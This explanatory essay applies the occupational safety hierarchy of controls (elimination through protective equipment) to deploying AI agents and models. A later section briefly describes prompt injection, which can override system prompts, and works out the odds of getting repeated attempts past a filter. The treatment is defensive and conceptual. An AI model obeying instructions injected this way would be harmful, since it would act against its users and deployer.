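# Applying the occupational safety hierarchy of controls to AI deployment

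## The five levels of the hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists use the hierarchy of controls to decide how to deal with a danger at work. It ranks protective measures in order of preference, from removing the danger to equipping people to withstand it. The best-known version, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Specialists developed the ranking for dangers such as solvents and saw blades, but anyone who deploys an AI system faces the same basic choice between changing the dangerous thing and changing the behaviour of the people near it.

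A hazard is something that can cause harm. In a print shop that uses solvent-based ink, the solvent is a hazard because it evaporates from wet ink into a vapour that is bad to breathe and can catch fire. Exposure is contact between a hazard and the people or things it can harm, such as a press operator breathing that vapour through a shift. Risk is the chance that the hazard causes harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. A sealed drum of solvent in a locked store is as much a hazard as an open tray of it beside the press, but its risk is much lower because nobody is breathing vapour from it. A control is any measure that removes a hazard or lowers its risk.

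### One hazard at each level

Elimination, in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, means removing the hazard at its source. NIOSH prefers it to all other controls because it makes exposure impossible. For the print shop, it means work that uses no solvent. Perhaps the customer would be just as happy with a file to put online. People often forget to consider this option. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* mentions a worker who had to take a chemical sample, and asks whether anyone had checked that the sample was necessary. Jensen (2007) points out in *Risk Reduction Strategies* that elimination has a limit, since some things are useful because of the property that makes them dangerous, such as a saw blade, which needs sharp teeth to cut.

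Substitution means replacing the source of the hazard with something safer. NIOSH's example is a switch from solvent-based to plant-based printing inks. The employer has to compare the new risks with the old ones, since a substitute can bring new hazards. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment report to the US Congress, describes how industry replaced petroleum naphtha with carbon tetrachloride, which turned out to be toxic. By 1985 scientists suspected that two of the solvents that had replaced carbon tetrachloride were toxic too.

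Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it from reaching people. The shop still uses solvent ink, but encloses the press and fits an extraction hood that draws the vapour away. It might add an interlock, a mechanism that prevents a dangerous action unless a set condition is met, so that the press cannot run while its cover is open. According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls are part of the equipment's original design and block the hazard at its source. They need little action from users, who cannot tamper with them. They also do not interfere with the work. If the hood hides the paper from the operator, someone will eventually push it aside.

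Administrative controls change how people work to make exposure shorter, less frequent or less intense. NIOSH lists training, job rotation, rest breaks, limits on who may enter a hazardous area, and adjustments to the speed of a production line. If the shop's operators take turns at the press, the air beside it stays just as bad, but each operator breathes it for less of the day.

Personal protective equipment is gear that workers wear, such as gloves, safety glasses or, in this case, a respirator. It works only when they wear it correctly every time. Even when the equipment is cheap to buy, someone has to choose the right model, replace worn parts, train the staff and check that these arrangements still work. NIOSH tells employers not to rely on such equipment alone when other effective options exist. They must still provide it until better controls are ready, or when those controls cannot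 reduce exposure enough.

The most important boundary in the hierarchy is between the third and fourth levels. NIOSH explains that the first three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the last two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls are therefore design controls, which are part of the system or its surroundings. Rules, approval steps, warnings, training courses and respirators are behaviour-dependent controls, which work only if people act correctly each time. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, since even an engineering control such as an extraction hood needs someone to maintain its fan. The risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place is called the residual risk.

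### Where the ranking came from

No single person invented the hierarchy. The idea behind it goes back at least to Thomas Legge, who became Britain's first medical inspector of factories in 1897 and worked on lead poisoning. The Pump Handle (2009), a public health blog, quotes his axiom that until the employer has done everything possible, "the workman can do next to nothing to protect himself".

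In the United States, the ranking developed in technical standards, which the Office of Technology Assessment traces through several editions. A 1938 standard on protective equipment set no order of preference, but its commentary did: "It is obviously better to remove the hazard, when this is possible." The commentary gave the example of granite cutting, where an exhaust system that removes the dust is preferable to a mask. The 1959 revision put the preference in the text of the standard and described respirators as a supplement to other measures. In 1969, a separate standard on respirators made preventing air contamination the "primary objective." The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, copied the paragraph containing that objective word for word into its first rules in 1971.

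These texts relied on a simple model in which a hazard travels from a source, along a path, to a worker. A control can act at any of these three points, and the principle was to act as near the source as possible. The simplest version had only two ranks, with engineering controls (which then included substitution) above protective equipment.

Elimination became a separate level at the top partly because of people who worked on injuries rather than on dust and fumes. The National Safety Council, a private US body, published a four-step list for preventing accidents: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train people to avoid it, and give them protective equipment. In 1973 the injury researcher William Haddon proposed ten strategies for reducing damage of every kind, beginning with not creating the hazard. In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen credits Haddon's list with a first step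 that safety specialists worldwide now accept. By 2009 NIOSH was publishing the five levels in their present form, though it called them only "one representation" of the hierarchy.

By then NIOSH had also begun to promote applying the ranking at the design stage. Manuele (2008), in *Prevention through Design (PtD)*, describes a study of injury and illness investigations from the early 1990s. More than 35% of the reports implied some fault in the design of the workplace or the work method, yet the investigators proposed remedies that did not change the design. The National Safety Council responded in 1995 by creating an Institute for Safety through Design, which closed on schedule ten years later. In July 2007 NIOSH launched a national initiative called Prevention through Design. About 225 people attended the launch workshop in Washington, according to *Prevention through Design*, an introduction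 by NIOSH's director (Howard, 2008). Other countries had acted earlier; Britain, for example, had required construction companies, project owners and architects to address safety at the design stage since 1994.

The initiative asks designers to anticipate hazards and remove them before anyone has to work with the result. Schulte, Rinehart and colleagues (2008), in *National Prevention through Design (PtD) Initiative*, write that this moves responsibility "away from individual workers and up the hierarchy of controls". They add that designers also need the businesses that buy equipment to ask for safer designs. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest levels to add to an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still under development. For example, a shop choosing its first press can pick one that runs on plant-based ink, but switching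 would be more expensive for a shop that already owns three solvent presses. Designers can work at any level of the hierarchy, as NIOSH's *The State of the National Initiative on Prevention through Design* (2014) acknowledges, but design is most effective when it eliminates hazards.

In practice, workplaces seem to have fallen well short of the hierarchy. Roelofs, Barbeau and colleagues (2003), in *Prevention Strategies in Industrial Hygiene*, searched the research literature of 1994 to 1999 for articles about controls on chemical hazards in real workplaces and found 92. Of these, 72% mentioned engineering controls, mostly ventilation, but only 11% described an employer putting in place a measure that reduced the hazard at its source. Two articles explicitly discussed the hierarchy. Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what employers do, but these were written largely by and for specialists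 trained in the hierarchy.

### Other versions of the list

NIOSH's five levels are one of several arrangements, which can confuse readers who compare sources. *The hierarchy of control*, from the Australian state regulator WorkSafe Victoria, lists isolation separately. Isolation means keeping people and hazards apart, for instance with concrete barriers between pedestrians and moving vehicles, and NIOSH would call it an engineering control. WorkSafe Victoria also ranks substitution, isolation and engineering equally, below elimination, whereas NIOSH puts substitution above engineering. Roelofs and colleagues note that some versions place engineering controls first and treat substitution as one kind of engineering control. A single measure can also fit more than one category. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), from the International Labour Organization, treats dropping one of three degreasing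 steps as an engineering control, although for the worker who used to do that step it looks a lot like elimination.

Sources also differ on where warnings belong. WorkSafe Victoria counts a warning sign as an administrative control. According to Jensen, US consensus standards make warnings a separate level, below engineering controls and above administrative ones. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) groups warnings, procedures and protective equipment together at the bottom.

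Machinery manufacturers follow a shorter list. The international standard ISO 12100 has three steps: make the design safe, add guards and other protective devices, and then inform the user about the remaining risks through signs and manuals. *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls* (2011), an article on machinery safety, stresses that the manufacturer must take the steps in that order. The list stops at information because a manufacturer has no authority over the buyer's staff, so it cannot rotate them or make them wear gloves. Specialists in consumer products use much the same sequence and call it "design, guard, warn". *Design for Occupational Health and Safety* (2016) sets out a similar sequence for workplace safety: redesign or substitution, then blocking access to the hazard, then warning and training.

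Jensen thinks the longer lists rank strategies too finely. They usefully remind people of their options, but a strategy is not necessarily better than the one listed below it. Jensen instead groups nine strategies into three ranks: eliminating the hazard, engineering controls, and administrative methods. Strategies in the same rank count as equals, so there is no point in arguing about whether a warning sign outranks a pair of earmuffs. Jensen still separates design from behaviour, as do all the other versions here, and none of them puts a warning or a training course above a change to the design.

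### Training, and several controls at once

Training has two roles in NIOSH's scheme. It is an administrative control in its own right. For example, teaching operators to keep the lid on the solvent tin reduces the vapour that gets into the air. Training also teaches people to use the other controls, such as showing operators how to put on a respirator and supervisors how to recognise the sound of a failing extraction fan. Because this second kind of training adds to the protection that other equipment gives, it should not be judged as an alternative to that equipment.

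The Office of Technology Assessment also distinguishes training, which teaches people to recognise known hazards and use the available protection, from education, which prepares them to analyse new circumstances and unforeseen problems and to look for ways to remove hazards. For example, training teaches an operator to wear a respirator when using a hazardous ink, and education might lead the operator to ask why the shop still buys it.

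Employers normally combine levels. Jensen's example is a room that contains some flammable vapour. Ventilation keeps the vapour too dilute to ignite, rules keep sparks and flames out, monitors detect a rise in concentration, and an automatic system puts out any fire that starts. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2026) adds that physical barriers may work best when the employer also has safe procedures for working around them. Some controls do almost nothing on their own. A sign on the door of a noisy room doesn't protect anyone's hearing unless earmuffs are within reach, people know how to wear them, and someone enforces their use.

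The ranking is therefore an order in which to consider controls. The print shop first considers whether it can do without the solvent, then works down the list. It may well end up combining a less volatile ink, a hood over the press and a respirator for when the fan breaks. Starting with the respirator because it is the easiest thing to buy would go against the hierarchy.

### Terms for AI systems

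A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing text. The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it to use in a workplace, product or service. If the print shop sets up an agent to answer its customers' emails, the shop is the deployer and the company that built the agent is the developer. Sometimes one company is both. When they are separate, their roles are roughly like those of the press manufacturer and the print shop. The manufacturer can build a hood into the press, but only the shop can rotate the operators, and the shop would struggle to redesign the press itself.

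## Why the levels are ranked, and how good the evidence is

The case for ranking design controls above behaviour-dependent ones rests on three premises:

1. A control that needs no repeated human action fails less often than one that does.
2. A control at the source of a hazard protects everyone who might be exposed to it.
3. A built-in control keeps working when attention, staff and budgets change.

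All three are plausible, but each has exceptions. Most of the evidence on them comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies.

### Three reasons for the order

Small lapse rates add up when people repeat an action often. Suppose a press operator has to close a solvent tin 20 times a shift and remembers 999 times out of 1,000. Over a year of 220 shifts, the operator has to close the tin 4,400 times and misses about four of them. The chance of a year without any lapse is 0.999 to the power of 4,400, or about 1%. A spring-loaded lid closes by itself, so the operator doesn't have to remember.

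But a broken spring can do more damage than a forgetful operator. An operator who forgets the lid will probably close it next time, whereas a lid with a broken spring stays open until someone notices. If that takes a month, the tin stands open for much longer than it would have after four lapses. The usual answer is that a built-in control replaces thousands of actions with a few inspections, though this depends on how well the inspections are done. A monthly check of the spring is 12 actions a year, and the employer can make one person responsible for them.

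A guard on a saw protects everyone who uses the saw, while training protects at most the people who attend. Dyreborg and colleagues describe a safety education programme on a large Italian construction project that recruited only 29% of the workforce.

On the other hand, a saw guard protects workers only from the saw, while a worker who understands the site may notice a hazard that no designer anticipated. *What is a safety 'control'?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2026), a review of how specialists define and classify controls, reports that existing methods for choosing controls work well in common scenarios but often fail to prevent deaths in abnormal ones. However, Dyreborg and colleagues found that the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent every kind of injury at once without addressing specific hazards. The objection still has some force, because nobody can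 build a guard for a hazard that nobody has identified.

The durability argument is partly about money. According to NIOSH, engineering controls can cost more to install but are often cheaper to run. According to Southern Utah University's staff safety page, *Hierarchy of Controls*, administrative controls and protective equipment are fairly cheap to set up but can be very costly to sustain. A manager who needs to cut spending can save money by canceling next year's refresher course, but not by removing a wall that is already built.

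Some equipment needs more continuing support than a wall does. One hospital programme in Dyreborg and colleagues' review gave staff mechanical lifts for moving patients, along with training and new procedures. Back injuries fell while the hospital was introducing the programme, but the improvement later faded. The hospital had less money for the programme, nowhere convenient to store the lifts and nobody in charge of them, and interest waned. A defender of the premise can reply that these lifts were never really built in, since staff had to decide to use them each time. In three care homes that installed ceiling lifts, injuries fell gradually over four years, ending 44% lower. The reply seems right for mechanical equipment of this kind, but it narrows the premise to the claim that a control lasts when it is part of the normal way to do the job.

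### Evidence from injury studies

Of the 100 studies, 16 were randomised trials. Another 30 compared a group before and after a change with a group that had not changed, and 54 measured injuries repeatedly over time. Some studies tested several interventions, for a total of 120. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 32% of these evaluations as high quality and 42% as low. They stopped searching for studies in July 2015.

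The table gives their main results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of injury with and without a measure. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the measure halved the odds. The 95% confidence interval, in brackets, is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the result could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio, randomised | Odds ratio, not randomised | Strength of evidence |
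|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Strong |
| Programmes combining individual and organisational measures | Up to 1 year | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | Moderate |
| Enforcement of safety law | 1–3 years | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | Moderate |
| Counselling and group discussion | 1–3 years | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) | Limited |
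| Teaching and education | Up to 1 year | None | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Limited |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | None | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | Limited |
| Administrative controls | Up to 3 years | None | None | Insufficient |

Engineering controls come out best overall, although for the first three measures the randomised result is closer to 1 than the non-randomised one. The most useful examples concern needlestick injuries. Two studies followed hospitals that trained staff to use safer devices and then removed the old ones. Injuries fell by 80% in one and 51% in the other. At a Texas hospital that introduced safer syringes but left the old ones within reach, injuries fell by 22%. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if a control works better when nobody has to choose it.

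In West Virginia, logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had 73% lower odds of injury than the rest of the industry. The companies that could afford the machines may have been safer employers anyway. A separate state initiative gave company representatives eight hours of training, backed by site visits and incentives, and had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.00).

Dyreborg and colleagues also compared passive engineering controls, which work automatically, with active ones, which someone has to operate. In the studies that followed injuries over time, the odds ratios were almost identical, at 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. The main difference is that the estimate for active controls is less certain, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.01. Dyreborg and colleagues take these results as a sign that passive controls work better, but the needle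 studies are much better evidence for that.

Combined programmes did better when they included an engineering control. One hospital programme reduced slips, trips and falls by 58% with new flooring, ice removal, better housekeeping, slip-resistant shoes and an awareness campaign. It is hard to know how much the campaign added. Every controlled study that combined individual and organisational measures included at least one engineering control, so there was no programme without one for comparison.

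Enforcement had small effects, but inspectors can reach a whole industry, so a 5% reduction may still prevent many injuries. A law's effect depends on what it requires. Needlestick injuries fell by about a third after legislation required employers to adopt safer devices, but a training requirement for surface miners made no meaningful difference.

Measures aimed at individuals mostly had little or no effect. *Occupational safety interventions directed at the group or organisational level* (2022), a short summary of the review by its publisher, the Campbell Collaboration research network, calls training "ineffective in the absence of other efforts". The main exception is group discussion. Drivers at a Swedish telephone company met three times, for about an hour each, to discuss road safety and how to improve it. Their odds of an accident fell by almost half. The company had agreed in advance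 to act on the drivers' suggestions, so changes by management may explain part of the improvement.

Few studies have tested a design control directly against a behavioural one, and their results are inconclusive. In one randomised trial on hospital wards, the odds of injury were 28% lower with safer needles and 55% lower after a one-hour interactive talk. In a study of young shop workers who opened boxes with blades, the odds were 49% lower with a safer cutter and 9% lower with training. None of these four reductions was statistically significant.

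### What the studies leave open

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that their findings agree with the hierarchy. That is fair when comparing design with attempts to change individuals, but the findings don't confirm the order of all five levels. Their category of engineering controls includes elimination and substitution, so the review can't show that either is better than a guard. The category also includes some protective equipment. Two of the strongest results came from a new uniform that covered New York firefighters' legs better and from surgeons wearing two pairs of gloves. NIOSH would put both at the bottom of the hierarchy. The reviewers found only two studies of administrative controls, too few to support any conclusion.

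The label "strong evidence" also needs some caution. Dyreborg and colleagues used it when at least three high-quality studies had consistent findings, meaning that most of the estimates pointed the same way. For engineering controls followed for more than three years, they rated the evidence from studies over time as limited and the effect as small, which fits poorly with the premise about durability.

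Raheemy and colleagues object that the hierarchy rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. They cite a 2020 study by the engineer Ralph Barnett, who examined 66 publications containing 21 versions of the hierarchy and concluded that such rankings generally lack a scientific foundation. This criticism seems correct about the detailed order but is less convincing about the broad preference for design. There is now some evidence for that preference, though less than one might expect after more than a century of factory inspection.

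More recent research has not filled the gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), carried out by the research institute RAND Europe, covers 53 reviews published since 2015, including the one by Dyreborg and colleagues. Twelve dealt with education and training, and only four with technology and engineering, a category that also included virtual reality. One team of reviewers looked for controlled studies of technical measures to reduce noise across a company and found none, although enclosing a noisy machine is a textbook engineering control.

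In one review of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three measured accidents or injuries. The others measured outcomes such as workers' knowledge or behavior, and improving these may not reduce injuries. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that most reviews that assessed the quality of their primary studies rated it poor to moderate. It also found that the evidence supports some measures in particular settings but no general conclusions across industries.

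One reason for the imbalance is that researchers can cheaply assign workers to a class at random, but few employers will rebuild a production line for an experiment. Dyreborg and colleagues include one paper mill that did rebuild a line, and accidents fell by more than half. However, the mill started with the unit where accidents were about six times as frequent as in the comparison unit, and an unusually bad record tends to improve somewhat on its own.

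### Effectiveness, reliability or burden

Part of the disagreement about evidence arises because it is unclear whether the hierarchy ranks controls by effectiveness or by preference. NIOSH describes its order as "based on general effectiveness". The National Safety Council's 1955 accident prevention manual, which Raheemy and colleagues discuss, called a similar list an "order of effectiveness and preference", as if the two were the same. But the more effective control may not be the preferable one. Suppose the print shop has to choose between an extraction hood and respirators.

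If the order ranks controls by measured effectiveness, it is a prediction of which control will reduce harm the most. The shop should use that prediction until it has measured how much vapour the operators breathe with each control. It should then pick whichever control gives the lower figure, regardless of rank.

If the order ranks reliability, the shop needs more than one good measurement. It also needs to know what happens on a night shift, or when a temporary worker's beard stops the mask from sealing. Raheemy and colleagues, who include Matthew Hallowell, describe his definition of a "direct control", which comes close to this reading. A measure qualifies if it targets a high-energy source, works when people have properly installed, verified and used it, and still works when someone makes an unintentional mistake during the task. "High energy" means more than about 1,500 joules, roughly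 the energy of a person falling two metres.

A control's level does not determine whether it passes this test. A fall-arrest harness passes, although it is protective equipment, because it catches a worker who slips. A permit that a supervisor signs before dangerous work begins does not pass. On the reliability reading, then, the shop should ask how each control fails before asking which level it belongs to.

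The third possibility is that the order ranks controls by the burden they put on workers. Respirators are hot and make breathing harder, and the operator has to wear one all shift because of a solvent the employer chose to buy. Lower-level controls require "significant effort by the affected workers", according to the Southern Utah University page. On this reading, the shop should fit the hood even if respirators protect equally well. Barnett's criticism doesn't apply to this argument, which is about fairness and doesn't depend on injury statistics.

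Ranking controls by the burden they place on operators alone could favour a hood that lets through more vapour than a respirator would, even though most operators would presumably rather be uncomfortable than ill. Burden is more useful for choosing between controls that protect about equally well. Reliability explains more of the traditional order, and it also explains why an engineering control that people can ignore should lose its usual advantage.

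### A neglected guard and a strict rule

The ranking is hardest to defend when a badly maintained guard is compared with a procedure that the employer strictly enforces. Suppose, using invented figures, that the guard prevents 99% of injuries when it is in place but is broken or missing 40% of the time. It then prevents 0.60 × 0.99, or about 59%, of injuries overall. If the procedure prevents 90% of injuries when workers follow it, and they follow it 95% of the time, it prevents 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The guard would have to be in place more than 86% of the time to do better.

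There are real cases of both kinds. A metalworking company in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still didn't comply after two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and were still low ten years later. When two US hospitals provided mobile patient lifts with a policy of minimal manual lifting, staff rarely used the lifts. Injuries did not change at one hospital. Reported injuries fell at the other, but Dyreborg and colleagues suspect that staff there were just reporting fewer of them, because each clinical unit now had to pay for its own injuries.

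The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. It comes from one workplace with no comparison group, and workers who got hurt without goggles had good reason not to report it. Even so, a 93% fall that lasted ten years is difficult to dismiss. It shows that protective equipment, the lowest level of the hierarchy, can work very well when an employer is willing to enforce its use.

The employer in the calculation should still repair the guard. A repaired guard, with an interlock that stops the machine when the guard is off, would probably protect people better than either the broken guard or the procedure does now. The procedure can cover the time until the repair, but the employer cannot reasonably count the broken guard as an engineering control and relax the procedure because of it.

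### How binding the order is

The hierarchy has exceptions, so it is not a law. For example, the Norwegian eye-protection rule did better than the neglected lifts. There is also almost no evidence on the order of neighbouring levels. The hierarchy is closer to a default, the option to take when nothing else is known, but a default is easy to abandon because an employer can always find a design change inconvenient. *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, an article for product manufacturers in *In Compliance Magazine*, criticizes the hierarchy for giving no guidance on when a guard or a warning is acceptable instead of a change to the design.

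The order works best as a burden of proof. Anyone who wants to rely on a behaviour-dependent control should explain why a design control is not practicable, and show that people follow the rule or wear the equipment. Safety specialists often use the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which means any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth. Raheemy and colleagues point out that this threshold is subjective, so people will still disagree about particular cases. But the disagreement will be about costs and risks, which the employer will have to state.

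The burden of justifying a lower-ranked control should be heaviest when someone tries to change individual behaviour instead of using a design control, because the evidence for that ranking is the best. It should be light when someone chooses engineering over substitution, since no study here distinguishes between them. Someone who chooses a design control must also show that it is in place, that it works and that people cannot easily bypass it.

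The injury figures do not apply to AI, because Dyreborg and colleagues counted only physical injuries and Raheemy and colleagues excluded AI risks from their review. The burden of proof can still apply where its premises hold for AI. If a company lets an agent delete files and relies on an employee to approve each deletion, it should be able to explain why the agent needs that ability and show how often employees stop mistaken deletions. If it instead confines the agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files the agent can reach, it should be able to show that someone has recently tested those limits.

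## What counts as a hazard and a control in an AI system

A deployer has to identify the hazard before choosing a control. In a print shop this is easy, because the solvent comes in a labelled drum. In an AI system, the hazard may be something the system can do, something it has access to, an answer it gives, or the way people rely on it.

### Hazards and the people they harm

In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, Hillel Wayne recalls an accident as a junior software developer. With one command window open on a local machine and another connected to the company's live system, Wayne ran a query in the wrong one and had to learn how to restore a database from a backup. Wayne identifies the hazard as the live window's unrestricted privileges. An agent with the same privileges would be the same kind of hazard, even if it had never made a mistake. According to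 *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, once an agent uses tools, its risks extend beyond wrong answers to actions, identity and permissions.

A wrong answer becomes dangerous when someone acts on it, so the danger depends on the use. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and could harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods, and could lose money if fraudsters learn to fool it. Both control how they deploy the model, but not how the developer trained it.

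Reliance can be a hazard even when the system is usually right. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature, failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that US investigators found the car's design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance and warnings. Reliance could also count as exposure, since it brings the driver into contact with the system's errors, but a designer can change it in either case.

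An AI system can harm people who have never used it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk classification system. Workers can also be subject to a system they don't control. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that schedules workers, sets their goals and evaluates their performance. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* links such management to worse health, partly through a loss of autonomy, and recommends designing the software to protect it. Controls at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as training, are therefore less useful than they are in a factory, because an employer can't train every pedestrian.

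Some harm is also deliberate. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes, classifies risks partly by whether someone intends them. People try to get malicious instructions past an AI system's filter, whereas nobody tries to push solvent vapour past the print shop's extraction hood. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a filter stops 99% of such attempts. An attacker who sends 100 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one through. The real figure could be lower if the versions all fail for the same reason, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

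The choice of hazard can also change a control's level. If the print shop takes away its email agent's ability to delete files, and that ability was the hazard, the shop has eliminated the hazard. If the hazard was the agent itself, the shop has only restricted it, which is an engineering control. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the change is a design control either way. It helps to write down the harm first (here, lost files) and then the specific thing that could cause it.

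### Earlier attempts to adapt safety engineering

Researchers began applying safety engineering to machine learning well before companies gave language models access to their files. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defined safety as reducing both the risk of serious harm and the uncertainty about it. Uncertainty here means the odds are unknown, for example because a hospital's patients differ from the people in the training data. The paper took four strategies from a 2008 paper by the risk researchers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) added worked examples, including a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months.

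Inherently safe design means leaving the hazard out, as when an airship's builder avoids hydrogen. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommended models that people can interpret and inputs that cause the outcome. The IBM model consisted of readable rules, and its developers noticed that some rules depended on contracts that bound an acquired company's staff to IBM for a fixed period. Those rules would have given wrong predictions once the contracts ended.

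Safety reserves are margins for error. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss from model h's errors under conditions θ, and R\*(θ) the lowest expected loss the designer could have achieved by knowing those conditions in advance. The designer chooses h to keep the largest value of R(h, θ)/R\*(θ) across conditions small, so that the model is never much worse than the best one. Another kind of reserve limits the risk of harm for a protected group to, say, 5/4 of the risk for everyone else.

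Safe failure means a system stays safe when it can't do its job, as an electrical fuse does. For example, a model can decline to make a prediction and pass the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that a model's apparent confidence means little in cases unlike its training data, so they recommend that a person always examine such cases. One such case was an IBM employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training, posted warnings and publishing data for outsiders to inspect.

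Of the three strategies that sound like design controls, two depend on people more than their names suggest. An interpretable model is safer only if someone reads it and removes the bad rules, and when a model declines to predict, safety depends on the person who takes over. Both papers predate agents built on language models, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to permissions or prompt injection.

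Wayne's adaptation is closer to the hierarchy and covers all five levels. For substitution, Wayne replaces the live database with a read-only copy. The engineering controls include restricted permissions and automatic logouts, and the administrative ones include a policy that junior developers stay out of the live system. Wayne separates substitution from engineering by the rule of thumb that engineering controls can fail but substitutions can't. Someone may set a permission incorrectly, whereas a command run on the copy shouldn't be able to destroy the original. Wayne admits the rule is imperfect.

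Wayne doesn't count backups as controls because the hierarchy is about preventing injury, not recovering from it. This seems too strict, since Wayne does accept a database that records deletions without erasing anything as a substitution, and that also works by making mistakes reversible. An automatic backup makes a loss less severe, so it counts as a control too.

Lukas Schwab, who writes about software, classes anything that engineers must read, enforce in code review, or learn in training as an administrative control. He classes an automated test that detects when a change has broken something as an engineering control. After an incident, Schwab suggests that teams label each proposed fix by its level in the hierarchy. Otherwise they tend to add one weak measure after another, and may overlook the option of deleting sensitive data that they no longer use.

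### Three questions for sorting a control

The following questions help to place a control:

1. Does it work if nobody does anything?
2. Does it take effort to break or effort to follow?
3. Does it limit what the system can do, or only what it tends to do?

Asking whether a control works if people do nothing reflects NIOSH's boundary between design and behaviour. Taken literally, the question makes a confirmation box look perfect, since nothing happens until someone clicks. A more useful test is whether the control works when people carry on with their work but take no extra care.

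The question about effort comes from Wayne. A developer who is tired or in a hurry can break a rule by forgetting it, but getting around a missing password takes deliberate effort.

A control on an AI system may limit what the model can do or only influence what it tends to do. This distinction is new with AI, because a saw has no tendencies to influence. A measure that shapes a model's behaviour may need no human effort and still fail when the model receives an unusual input. Removing an ability is a firmer limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot contact outside services and therefore cannot leak data through them, whatever instructions it receives. The agent could still leak data by some other route.

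The difference matters to employers because they can check one kind of limit much more easily than the other. In November 2024 Howard and Schulte, in *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers*, wrote that employers and safety specialists would find it burdensome to acquire the skills to verify an AI system independently. They discuss five options: 

- building those skills, with help from AI that is easier to explain
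- evaluating systems jointly with developers
- independent audits
- certification
- structured methods such as a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use

They caution that design faults may stay hidden until deployment, and that very little detailed guidance exists. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI hazards to workers, also found little literature on controlling those hazards, most of it based on opinion and experience. A print shop is unlikely to establish how a model will respond to every possible email, but it can log in with the agent's account and try to delete a file.

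### Applying the questions

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It resembles a machine guard because it works without any care from the user and takes effort to defeat. But the model usually keeps the ability to do what it declines to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls such training necessary but insufficient. A developer can instead try to limit the ability itself by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) groups data filtering and later training as "model-level" interventions, which describes where developers apply them, although the two can fail in different ways.

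**A system prompt** is a set of standing instructions a deployer gives a model, such as never to quote a price that isn't on the list. It is a design control by NIOSH's test because nobody has to remember it each time. Otherwise it is like a notice on a workshop wall that the model, rather than a worker, has to follow. It affects only what the model tends to do, and a prompt injection may override it. Some developers train models to give the system prompt priority over other text, but a deployer still shouldn't treat it as a barrier.

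An output filter checks what a model produces before it takes effect. A filter that blocks every message to an address outside an approved list limits what the system can do. One that uses a second model to judge whether a message looks harmful depends on that model's tendencies. Both are engineering controls, but the fixed list is easier to test.

**A typed confirmation** requires the user to type something before a dangerous command runs. Wayne considers "y" a weak version, because people who type it all day on a test system will also type it on the live one. In the stronger version, they have to type the database's name, so someone who types the test system's name out of habit can't run the command on the live one. Wayne treats this as an engineering control but accepts that it could be administrative. The software provides an interlock, but people still have to notice which name they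 are typing. If an agent runs the command, the confirmation may not protect anything, since the agent can type the name too.

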